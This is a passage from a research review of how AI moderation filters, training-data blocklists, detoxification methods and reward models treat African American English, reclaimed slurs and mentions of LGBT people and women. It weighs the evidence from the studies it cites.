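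Across all the longer texts, however, the ratio was largest for men. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 3% of these texts overall, but five times that share of those about men. Claude wrongly flagged 8% overall and about 25% of those about men. The content of the films probably explains this more than the word "man" does. Proebsting and colleagues counted a plot as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, and such films can include shootings and fights. When they read samples of the wrongly flagged plots and other longer texts, violence was the most common theme for most of the systems. If films about men are more violent, the filters may have been reacting to the violence, which the comparison did not control for.

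Perspective came closest to parity. Its worst ratio was 1.58, for short texts about LGBT people, and most of its other ratios were close to 1. Jigsaw had been working on identity terms since the study by Dixon and colleagues, so Perspective's results suggest that sustained effort can reduce the error. But the improvement can be narrow. OpenAI had trained its filter on template sentences much like Jigsaw's. When Proebsting and colleagues tested it on Jigsaw's sentences, it wrongly flagged almost none for most groups, but it flagged sentences about LGBT people at 3.6 times its overall rate.

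### Reclaimed slurs

Slurs are a harder case than identity terms, because the same sentence can be harmless from one author and abusive from another. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves without hostility. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected tweets containing slurs from people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned the tweets into 109 templates and filled each with eight different slurs in turn. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether the resulting texts were harmful. They considered 15.5% harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author did not.

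Dorn and colleagues gave the same posts to two toxicity classifiers and three language models. Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the posts that would be harmful even if a member of the group wrote them. But only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful by that standard, barely more than the 15.5% it would have got by flagging every post. The same verdicts would be too lenient if the posts came from outsiders, because none of the five models caught more than 64% of the posts that would then be harmful.

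The language models' scores depended heavily on which of the eight slurs a post contained. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments. The error rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday posts, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that one of the classifiers had already scored as highly toxic.

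They also report that the models did worst when the text made clear that the author belonged to the group, for example by saying "some of us". That conclusion is doubtful because it rests on F1, a score that combines the share of harmful posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The published figures suggest that only 15 of these 464 posts were harmful, and F1 is usually low when harmful posts are that rare. The same figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in this subset, compared with roughly 80% of all the harmless posts by group members. The clues seem to have helped a little, though the error rate was still very high.

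Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, extended the test to three communities. They took 300 social media posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word from an earlier study, in which members of those communities had labelled each use as reclaimed or not. They compared the majority label with the classifications from four general language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective.

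Across the three slurs, agreement between the systems and the community labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word, which people of all kinds use casually. For the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged all of the reclaimed uses as harmful and nearly all of the derogatory ones.

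These results need cautious reading because WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to a chatbot, not social media posts, and Chance and Chang had to translate its output into their two labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the labels, also found that members of the same community disagree about such posts, most of all about the n-word. This disagreement limits how closely any system could match the majority, but it cannot explain why a filter flags every reclaimed use.

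### Does reasoning about context help?

Older classifiers relied almost entirely on the text and the patterns in their training labels. A language model can also be given a written policy and facts about the author, and it can reason before classifying the text. This matters more now that Jigsaw is retiring Perspective and platforms are turning to language models for moderation.

Dorn and colleagues found that telling the models that the author belonged to the group made little difference to how accurately they judged posts by group members. Adding four worked examples with step-by-step reasoning helped more. The share of flags that were correct rose from 18% to 31% for GPT-3.5, from 19% to 40% for Llama 2, and from 24% to 32% for Mistral, but Mistral then caught only 28% of the harmful posts, down from 65%. Most flags were still wrong for all three models. The models were also told that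 the author belonged to the group, which platforms often do not know.

Chance and Chang gave the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. This improved the classifications of four systems, including GPT-4o, and worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations repeated the wording of the definitions whichever classification they gave, which suggests that the definitions changed the explanations more than how the models interpreted the posts.

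When Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They attributed the improvement to general leniency. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the model partly distinguished the two, but the change would also let more real abuse through.

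All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 could handle the same posts. They do show that using a language model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Systems built for moderation were no better as a class than general models, and results varied widely between systems. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and also found that whether a sentence counted as hate speech depended largely on the system used. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more on statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about education or class. Developers may have paid more attention to the first three.

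Some recent filters make few mistakes on harmless text overall. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a filter that reasons in its internal state instead of writing its reasoning out. The filter wrongly flagged 10 of the 250 harmless prompts (4%) in XSTest, a set designed to catch filters that react to alarming words. The paper doesn't break these errors down by group. They would matter little if spread evenly, but if all ten fell in one of the test's 25-prompt categories, the filter would be blocking 40% of that category.

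## Whose text does harm filtering remove from training data?

Mistakes in filtering training data are hard to undo once the model is trained. Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is too large for people to read, so developers use software to choose what to keep. They filter the captioned pictures that train image generators in similar ways.

### How filters choose what to drop

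The simplest filter is a blocklist of banned words, which usually deletes a whole document if it contains a single match, whatever the context. A developer who uses a toxicity classifier instead must choose the score above which to delete a document. Jigsaw suggests anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 for Perspective, depending on the developer's goals. A filter that uses a classifier will also make the errors described earlier on harmless AAE and identity terms.

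Quality filters define what to keep, whereas blocklists and toxicity classifiers define what to remove. The developer picks reference text, such as Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users recommended, and trains a classifier to tell it apart from random web pages. The filter then drops pages that look too different from the reference text, including harmless ones written in an unusual way.

Quality filters are not meant to remove harmful text, and they remove little of it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested one that used Wikipedia as its reference. It dropped 15% of all the sentences they tested, but only about 10% of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that models trained on quality-filtered web text produced 7 to 11% more toxic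 text than a model trained on the unfiltered text. Books may help to explain this, because in a second collection that the researchers analysed, they scored high on quality but also had the most profanity and sexual content. Evidence about quality filters therefore cannot show how removing harmful text affects a model.

Outsiders often cannot tell which filters developers use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data. Early models such as BERT were trained on Wikipedia and books with no harm filter. Some later developers published their word lists or classifiers. But the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and seven other model families did not mention a method for filtering harmful text, and the report on Gemini said only that Google removes it according to its own policies. Tests of public filters therefore may not reflect what the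 leading developers do now.

### The C4 blocklist

The most closely studied blocklist is the one used to filter C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a popular training set made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The list was first made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the text, because longer documents have more chances to contain a banned word. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest.

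The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as AAE and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. Web pages rarely state who wrote them, so Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

Later work supports the size of this gap but casts doubt on the dialect labels. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same dialect model on both versions of C4, and its counts imply that the blocklist removed about 37% of AAE documents. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics then read a sample. They found features of AAE in 45% of the documents that the model rated 50 to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

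The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles that of AAE tweets, not for AAE as its speakers would recognise it. Filtering seems to have made real AAE rarer too. Deas and colleagues also ran a program that detects 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as the missing verb in "he running", and all 17 were less common in the filtered version.

For identity terms, Dodge and colleagues did not publish removal rates. They ranked 22 patterns of terms by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which can be written as

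PMI = log (removal rate of documents with the term ÷ removal rate of all documents)

A positive value means that documents with the term were removed more often than average. Words for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest values, and terms for race and ethnicity had lower ones. Since "heterosexual" is in the top group, the list probably flags any discussion of sexuality, not only discussion of minorities. But gay and lesbian people are described by their orientation far more often than straight people are, so more of the text about them is at risk of removal.

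### How much of the removed text was harmful?

Dodge and colleagues read samples of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Because the samples were small, each figure could be off by 12 or 13 percentage points. Most of the removed pages were therefore material the list was meant to catch, but some of the others discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

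They also sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, law, religion and the care of infants. The remaining 69% of documents also included harmful text, since some clusters consisted of hate speech, and a cluster about medicine can include offensive pages.

A more recent check suggests that filters often remove text people would keep. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and would have kept 88.5% of those that a training-data filter had flagged. This figure can't be applied to everything filters remove, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The two students also agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa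 of 0.46). They would have removed some sentences that every filter had passed, such as an advertisement for webcam sex.

The C4 blocklist also removed text that harms speakers of AAE. In the study by Deas and colleagues, the three speakers rated a larger share of texts as stereotyped, and as inappropriate for a language model to produce, in the unfiltered version of C4 than in the filtered one. This is only weak evidence in the blocklist's favour, because the speakers agreed no better than chance about which texts were stereotyped (a kappa of −0.02) and only slightly about which were inappropriate (0.19). They still rated about 25% of the AAE texts in the filtered version as stereotyped and 29% as inappropriate. Many of these contained a banned word that the writer had respelled or disguised with asterisks.

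### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether filters remove mentions of some groups of people more than others. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, found the names of people, and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. This gave them the person's gender and origin for about 128,000 mentions per sample. They ran seven filters and counted the mentions each removed. In the table, the Shutterstock list is the C4 blocklist under another name, Hatebase is a list of slurs, and the group names are the study's own.

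| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blocklists* | | | | |
| Shutterstock | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| *Toxicity classifiers* | | | | |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Jigsaw-trained classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
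| *Quality filters* | | | | |
| Wikipedia as reference | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| OpenWebText as reference | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men. Two of the toxicity classifiers removed them at three or four times the rate, but removed less than 1% of any group's mentions. Perspective removed almost nothing and treated the groups nearly alike. A developer can therefore avoid most of this gap by choosing a different filter, although Perspective flagged far fewer sentences overall than the other two classifiers.

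Part of the gap reflects what the Shutterstock list is meant to remove. Its most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude", and among pages about Western women, the harm filters most often removed those about pornographic actors. Some developers would want to remove such pages. Other matches make less sense to remove. "Dick" was also among the list's five most frequent matches, and some of those were probably men's names. One of Hatebase's most frequent matches was "married to".

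These removals barely change women's share of mentions in the data. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before any filtering and would account for 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, so this filter adds little to the existing gap. The OpenWebText quality filter, which removed more mentions of men, would raise women's share to 24.7%.

The study probably understates the effect of the C4 blocklist, because it removed single sentences, whereas C4 drops the whole document. It also counts only people well known enough to be in Wikidata. The follow-up by Stranisci and colleagues covers general words for gender as well as names. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the Shutterstock list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Hatebase flagged 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, which the researchers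 attribute to that list's lack of words about transgender people. Because the comparison includes only flagged sentences, these percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed.

### Quality filters and African American English

In the broadest comparison of filters on dialect, Deas and colleagues tested 14 quality filters, one language detector and only one toxicity filter, the classifier behind a training set called Dolma. They ran all 16 on web texts that the dialect model classed as AAE or white-aligned English with at least 80% confidence. Thirteen filters, including the toxicity filter, gave AAE lower average scores, which makes them more likely to remove it.

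The researchers compared average scores without applying the cut-offs that developers use, so the study does not show how much text each filter would remove. The dialect labels are also a problem, because the three speakers judged that the dialect model was usually wrong about C4 texts when its confidence was 80% or more. If the same is true of the texts in this study, many of them may be lists of search terms, which a good quality filter should reject in any dialect.

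The researchers also tested the filters on conversation transcripts, song lyrics and tweets, which are more reliable sources of AAE. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets. This suggests that the filters react strongly to the type of text as well as the dialect. The test cannot separate the two effects because it included no matching conversations in white-aligned English.

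### From text removed to capability lost

Removing a group's text from training data does not necessarily make a model less capable for that group. Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained without the removed text would perform poorly for minority groups, but they did not train any models to check. Neither did Stranisci and Hardmeier or Deas and colleagues.

A large gap in removal can lead to a much smaller gap in performance. Suppose that a model's loss on a dialect is proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the amount of training text in that dialect. The exponent is only an illustration, but language models' losses do tend to follow curves of this shape. With the removal rates from C4, the losses change as follows:

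- AAE, with 42% removed: 0.58^−0.1 ≈ 1.056, so the loss rises by 5.6%.
- White-aligned English, with 6.2% removed: 0.938^−0.1 ≈ 1.006, so the loss rises by 0.6%.

The gap of 36 percentage points in removal becomes a gap of 5 points in loss. The real effect could be even smaller, because dialects of English share most of their words and grammar, and a model can learn about one from text in another. If the removed pages were mostly search terms and advertisements, removing them might not weaken the model at all. But when a dialect has very little text, a model's knowledge of it may depend heavily on a few good sources, and a filter that removes those could do more damage than we would expect from the percentage.

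AAE was already rare in C4 before the blocklist. Deas and colleagues found that the dialect model classed about 11 in every 10,000 documents as AAE without the list and about 8 with it. Dropping the list would restore about three AAE documents per 10,000, but a language model trained on C4 would still learn overwhelmingly from other kinds of English.

The blocklist had a small, direct effect on Google's T5, which splits text into pieces using a vocabulary built from the filtered C4. No document in C4 contained the word "sex", so the vocabulary has no piece for it, and Dodge and colleagues found that T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex". They did not test whether this makes T5 worse at answering questions about sex or sexuality.

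### What happened when researchers trained on filtered text

The main experiment on trained models is more than three years old. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (very small by current standards), and varied the training data. For one set, they used a version of C4 without its blocklist and removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. They then trained each model further on question answering and on recognising hateful text, and compared it with a model trained on all the data.

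| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Perspective, above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Perspective, above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Perspective, above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Perspective, above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
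| C4 blocklist | 79% | not reported | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Stricter filtering made the models produce much less toxic text, but it also made them slightly worse at answering questions and somewhat worse at recognising toxicity. Worse recognition matters for the groups that hate speech targets, since it makes a model less useful for protecting them. Filtering with Perspective gave a better trade-off than the blocklist. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed slightly more text and harmed toxicity recognition just as much, but it reduced toxic output considerably more.

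Longpre and colleagues note that the filtered models may have done worse at question answering only because they had less text to learn from. Their other results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. A quality filter that kept 73% of the text raised question-answering scores by 1.2%, and removing the 8% of documents with the *lowest* toxicity scores raised them by 1.7%. However, both filters removed text selectively, so the researchers would have needed to remove the same amount at random to isolate the effect of quantity. They also trained each model only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

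In a more recent experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues added toxic text instead of removing it (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025). They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0 to 25%, the models got steadily better at detecting toxicity. A moderate share also slightly improved their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

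The toxic text also made the models easier to detoxify after training. Before any correction, a model trained on data containing 10% 4chan text produced more toxic text than one trained on C4 alone, with toxicity scores of 49.5 and 41.4 out of 100 on one set of prompts. The researchers then shifted both models' internal states slightly away from toxicity while the models generated text. The scores fell to 16.3 for the model trained with 4chan text and 36.3 for the other, and general language ability was almost the same in both. A developer who plans to correct a model later may therefore not need to filter its training data so strictly.

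These results weaken the case for strict filtering, but they do not show that it harms some groups more than others. Neither study reports how much capability models retain for each group. The 4chan experiment also does not restore the text that filters wrongly remove, such as ordinary pages by and about gay people. A model trained on more abusive posts about gay people, without more of those ordinary pages, could develop worse associations with the group.

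In 2021, Welbl and colleagues compared how models trained on filtered and unfiltered text performed for different demographic groups, and found the uneven losses described earlier. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison with newer filters or models. The evidence that harm filters remove text unevenly is therefore much stronger, and more recent, than the evidence that this makes models worse for particular groups.

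A new test would be fairly inexpensive. Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without its blocklist applied, and each training run by Li and colleagues took less than 12 hours on 16 chips. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes studying how bias arises in training with even smaller models, which need less compute. A researcher could train one model on each version of C4 and a third on unfiltered C4 with as much text removed at random as the blocklist removes, repeat each run several times, and test all the models on harmless text written by speakers of each dialect. If the blocklist model did worse on AAE than the random-removal model, and the difference was smaller for white-aligned English, the cause would be which text was removed, not just how much.

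## Does detoxifying a language model weaken it on minority dialects and identities?

Two groups of researchers tested this directly in 2021 by comparing language models with and without detoxification, meaning any step that makes a model write less toxic text. Both found that detoxification weakened the models more on African American English (AAE) and on text about minority groups than on other text. Their models were small and are now old. Developers today rely much more on preference training, for which the evidence is weaker and more mixed.

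### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2 medium, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. All four methods learned what counts as toxic from the same set of online comments, labelled by crowdworkers. The researchers left out comments that divided the raters.

The simplest method is to train the model further on only nontoxic comments, in the hope that it will unlearn toxic language as it adapts to them.

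PPLM ("plug and play language models"), described earlier, uses a small toxicity classifier to shift the model's internal (hidden) states while the model generates text.

GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to reweight the main model's word probabilities. In outline:

new probability of a word ∝ main model's probability × (chance that the text is nontoxic with that word)^ω

The exponent ω sets how strong the detoxification is. At zero, the main model's probabilities don't change. As ω rises, the effect of a small bias in the second model grows exponentially. Suppose the second model gives a sentence a 90% chance of being nontoxic with "gonna" and a 60% chance with "finna", an AAE word meaning "about to". Relative to "gonna", "finna" then becomes 1.5 times less likely when ω is 1 and about 58 times less likely when ω is 10.

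The last method is a filter. The model writes ten continuations, and PPLM's toxicity classifier picks the least toxic.

### Perplexity before and after

The researchers measured perplexity on tweets in AAE and on versions of the same tweets that people had rewritten in white-aligned English. They also collected 1,000 tweets with identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican". They used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from these sets, so the losses occurred on text that a developer would have little reason to suppress.

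PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets with identity terms. Loss per token therefore rose by 0.74 and 1.46 nats (the natural logarithms of 2.1 and 4.3), or about 0.72 nats more on the tweets with identity terms. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on the AAE tweets.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on the AAE tweets was about three times its perplexity on the white-aligned versions. Increasing ω, which strengthens GeDi's detoxification, raised the ratio to almost 400.

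The ratio of 400 does not mean the model became 400 times less useful in AAE, because perplexity is very sensitive to words that a method has almost ruled out, and a few of them can dominate the average. GeDi's usual setting, an ω of 30, made perplexity nearly infinite, so the researchers had to use 0.3 to compare it with the other methods. The PPLM result is a better guide to the size of the effect because it does not depend on an extreme setting.

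### What human raters saw

The researchers also had crowdworkers compare the models' writing. Each model continued the first half of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets for 30 tokens. For each example, three workers saw a continuation from the original GPT-2 next to one from a detoxified version. They chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which kept better to the topic and which was closer in style.

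All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually reduced quality too. More than 80% of the raters found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than the original model's, and every method except further training reduced fluency. The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts than on white-aligned prompts on every measure of quality, especially topic relevance. Raters chose GeDi's continuation as more relevant half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned prompts.

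For example, two prompts, one in white-aligned English and one in AAE, describe someone confronting a man who is disrespecting a woman. The PPLM version continued the white-aligned English prompt with an attempt to make the man leave the narrator alone, but continued the AAE prompt with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'".

This is one of the few studies to include people's judgments in a before-and-after comparison. Because raters compared each detoxified model with the original in both dialects, the original model's weakness in AAE cannot by itself explain the result. However, with only 50 prompts, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the margin would be larger if each prompt went to only some of the methods. Some raters may also have been unfamiliar with AAE. If that made their choices more random, it would have pulled the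 results towards an even split and hidden some of the damage.

### Other explanations for the GPT-2 results

The researchers blame the biased toxicity labels described earlier. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. They trained the methods on comments and tested them on tweets, and they acknowledge that this shift probably accounts for some of the rise in perplexity. If AAE tweets differ more from the comments than white-aligned tweets do, the shift could also account for some of the gap. To find out how much, researchers could train another copy of GPT-2 on randomly chosen comments, toxic or not. Any gap that appeared in this copy would come from the change of text, not from detoxification.

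The choice of tweets may have made the effect look smaller. Perspective tends to overestimate the toxicity of harmless text about minority groups, so filtering with it probably removed some of the harmless tweets that a detoxification method would suppress most.

GPT-2 medium is also a weak model by current standards, so results from it don't establish how large the effect would be in a current model. A stronger model may represent dialect and abuse more separately, which would allow a developer to suppress abuse without suppressing dialect.

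### A second test with filtered training data

Welbl and colleagues avoided the shift from comments to tweets in the training step. They trained their 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, with and without the pages that Perspective scored as toxic. Filtering widened the gap between AAE and white-aligned tweets, as described earlier, and created a new gap between sentences about men and women. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women than on those about men.

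The strictest filter made the model substantially worse overall, with an effect similar to training a model with less than a third of the parameters. The table gives the loss per token, where lower is better.

| Model | Web pages rated least toxic | Web pages rated most toxic | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, strictest filter | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
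| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

Filtering raised the loss far more on pages rated toxic, which complicates the result for AAE. Welbl and colleagues did not remove toxic tweets from their dialect test. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets. If the filter affected tweets as it affected web pages, this difference alone would add roughly 0.09 nats to the gap:

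(0.279 − 0.154) × (0.90 − 0.17) ≈ 0.09

Here 0.90 and 0.17 are the rises in loss on the pages rated most and least toxic. Some of those AAE tweets are harmless but were misjudged as toxic by Perspective, so their share of the 0.09 is a real decline in service. Others may contain abuse that the filter was supposed to make the model worse at predicting.

Welbl and colleagues also used very strict thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.2. They note that moderators normally use 0.7 to 0.9, and that Jigsaw's work to reduce bias in Perspective focused on higher scores. Removing only the pages with high scores would probably harm the model less unevenly across groups.

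In a test on general web prompts, human raters scored detoxified output within four percentage points of the unfiltered model's output on grammar, clarity and consistency. Welbl and colleagues did not split these ratings by dialect, so the ratings don't rule out a larger loss in African American English (AAE).

Filtering made the models less toxic when they continued AAE tweets. Human raters gave the unfiltered model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 for AAE tweets and 0.10 for white-aligned tweets. With the strictest filter, the averages fell to 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. The samples were too small to show whether toxicity fell more for one dialect than the other, but there was no sign that filtering protected AAE users less.

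Further detoxification could suppress identity terms even more. Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those produced with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 examples and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. A developer who kept trying to lower the model's Perspective scores would increasingly remove ordinary mentions of gay people.

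### When perplexity misses the damage

Perplexity can also understate harm. Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter on a model's outputs can hardly change it, however biased the filter is. Suppose the filter accepts texts it considers harmless and lets through only a small fraction ε of the others. The probability of any given document then falls to no less than ε times its original value. Spread over a document of n tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most

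−ln(ε) ÷ n

If a filter lets through one rejected text in 100 million and a document has 100 tokens, the loss can rise by at most 18.4 ÷ 100, or about 0.18 nats per token, where 18.4 is the natural log of 100 million. This limit applies even to a filter that rejects every text about women. Welbl and colleagues found that picking the least toxic of four outputs raised the loss by no more than 0.09 to 0.13 nats for every group they tested, but this shows very little about how evenly the filter treats those groups.

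A large gap in perplexity is therefore good evidence of uneven damage, but a small gap does little to rule it out. Evaluations also need human ratings or tests of the text the model writes, particularly for methods that select among finished outputs.

### Does preference training repeat the effect?

Preference training could disadvantage AAE in a similar way if the reward model scores AAE text less accurately. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and answers into AAE, then checked how often each model scored the better answer higher. All 17 were less accurate in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

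The errors could make a chat model either less safe or less helpful. One reward model, given the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN, but in the African American English (AAE) version it scored the PIN higher. Another reward model, given a question about where to have a sick dog put down, scored a sympathetic answer highest in Standard American English but a bare refusal highest in AAE.

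Mire and colleagues did not test chat models trained with these reward models, so the effect on users is unknown. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the conversion rather than the dialect, because students who spoke AAE had rated text with the same spelling rules as only moderately natural, at about 3 out of 5. A control with random misspellings would have shown how much accuracy falls for any unusual text.

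The evidence that reward models score AAE itself lower is even less consistent. When Mire and colleagues compared the two versions of each converted answer, all 17 reward models scored the SAE version higher. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. These pairs were mostly tweets with no prompt, unlike the text reward models normally score. Neither test is conclusive, but the results on human-written pairs are evidence against a general penalty for AAE.

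Some of the 17 also allow a before-and-after comparison. Developers had trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a language model to favour the better answers without a separate reward model. The score of a text is then

log (its probability after DPO ÷ its probability before DPO)

so it measures what the preference training changed. Three of the models have DPO in their names. On the human-written pairs, all three scored the AAE versions higher, which means that DPO had made AAE more likely relative to SAE. On the converted answers, they scored SAE higher. This is a thin basis for any conclusion, partly because the length of a text can affect its score, but it does not suggest that preference training consistently pushes models away from AAE.

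Yang tested ten newer reward models and also found that neither dialect consistently scored higher. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once with the problem worded in SAE and once in AAE. On average, scores were higher with the SAE wording for programming problems and slightly higher with the AAE wording for logic and planning. These differences probably have a limited effect on training, because a chat model learns mainly from which of several answers to the same prompt scores higher, and a bonus for the prompt's dialect raises all of those scores together. The accuracy drop in *Rejected Dialects* is more worrying because it concerns the ranking of answers.

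Chat models may still learn from reward models to reply in SAE. For prompts converted into AAE, all 17 reward models in Mire and colleagues' study scored SAE answers above AAE answers. Whether this is a loss depends on what users want. They cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE. But a user who asks for a story or a message in AAE would be worse served.

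### Prejudice that remains after human feedback

Preference training can also fail to protect AAE speakers from prejudice. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of language models on texts in AAE and SAE and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. The prompts never mentioned race. One AAE text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE counterpart began "I am so happy".

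The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, were also all negative. But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback had widened the difference between open and hidden stereotypes, because it improved what models say about a named group but didn't remove their associations with the dialect.

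These associations also affected decisions. The models matched AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs than SAE speakers. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing cannot fully explain the results.

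The problem also exists in more recent models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and found that all ten associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions of tenants, neighbours and roommates than SAE. Nigerian Standard English did better than SAE in the tenant test but worse in the more personal neighbour and roommate tests. Since speakers of Pidgin and of Nigerian Standard English share a nationality, the models seem to react partly to a dialect's social prestige.

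This evidence shows that training on human feedback reduces open prejudice more than prejudice triggered by dialect, which leaves AAE speakers under-protected. A developer who tests only prompts that name a group would overestimate how well the training had worked. The evidence does not show that the training makes models less capable in AAE.

### Gaps that exist before safety training

Much of the current gap between AAE and SAE probably has other causes. Yang tested nine base models, which have been through the main training but not the later stages that teach them to follow instructions and refuse requests. All nine had a higher loss on reasoning problems in AAE than on the same problems in SAE, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, which corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

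Preference and refusal training cannot have caused this gap, because the gap existed before that training began. Filtering the training data might have contributed, since developers often do this before they train a base model. But African American English is scarce in web text, which would produce a gap even without filtering.

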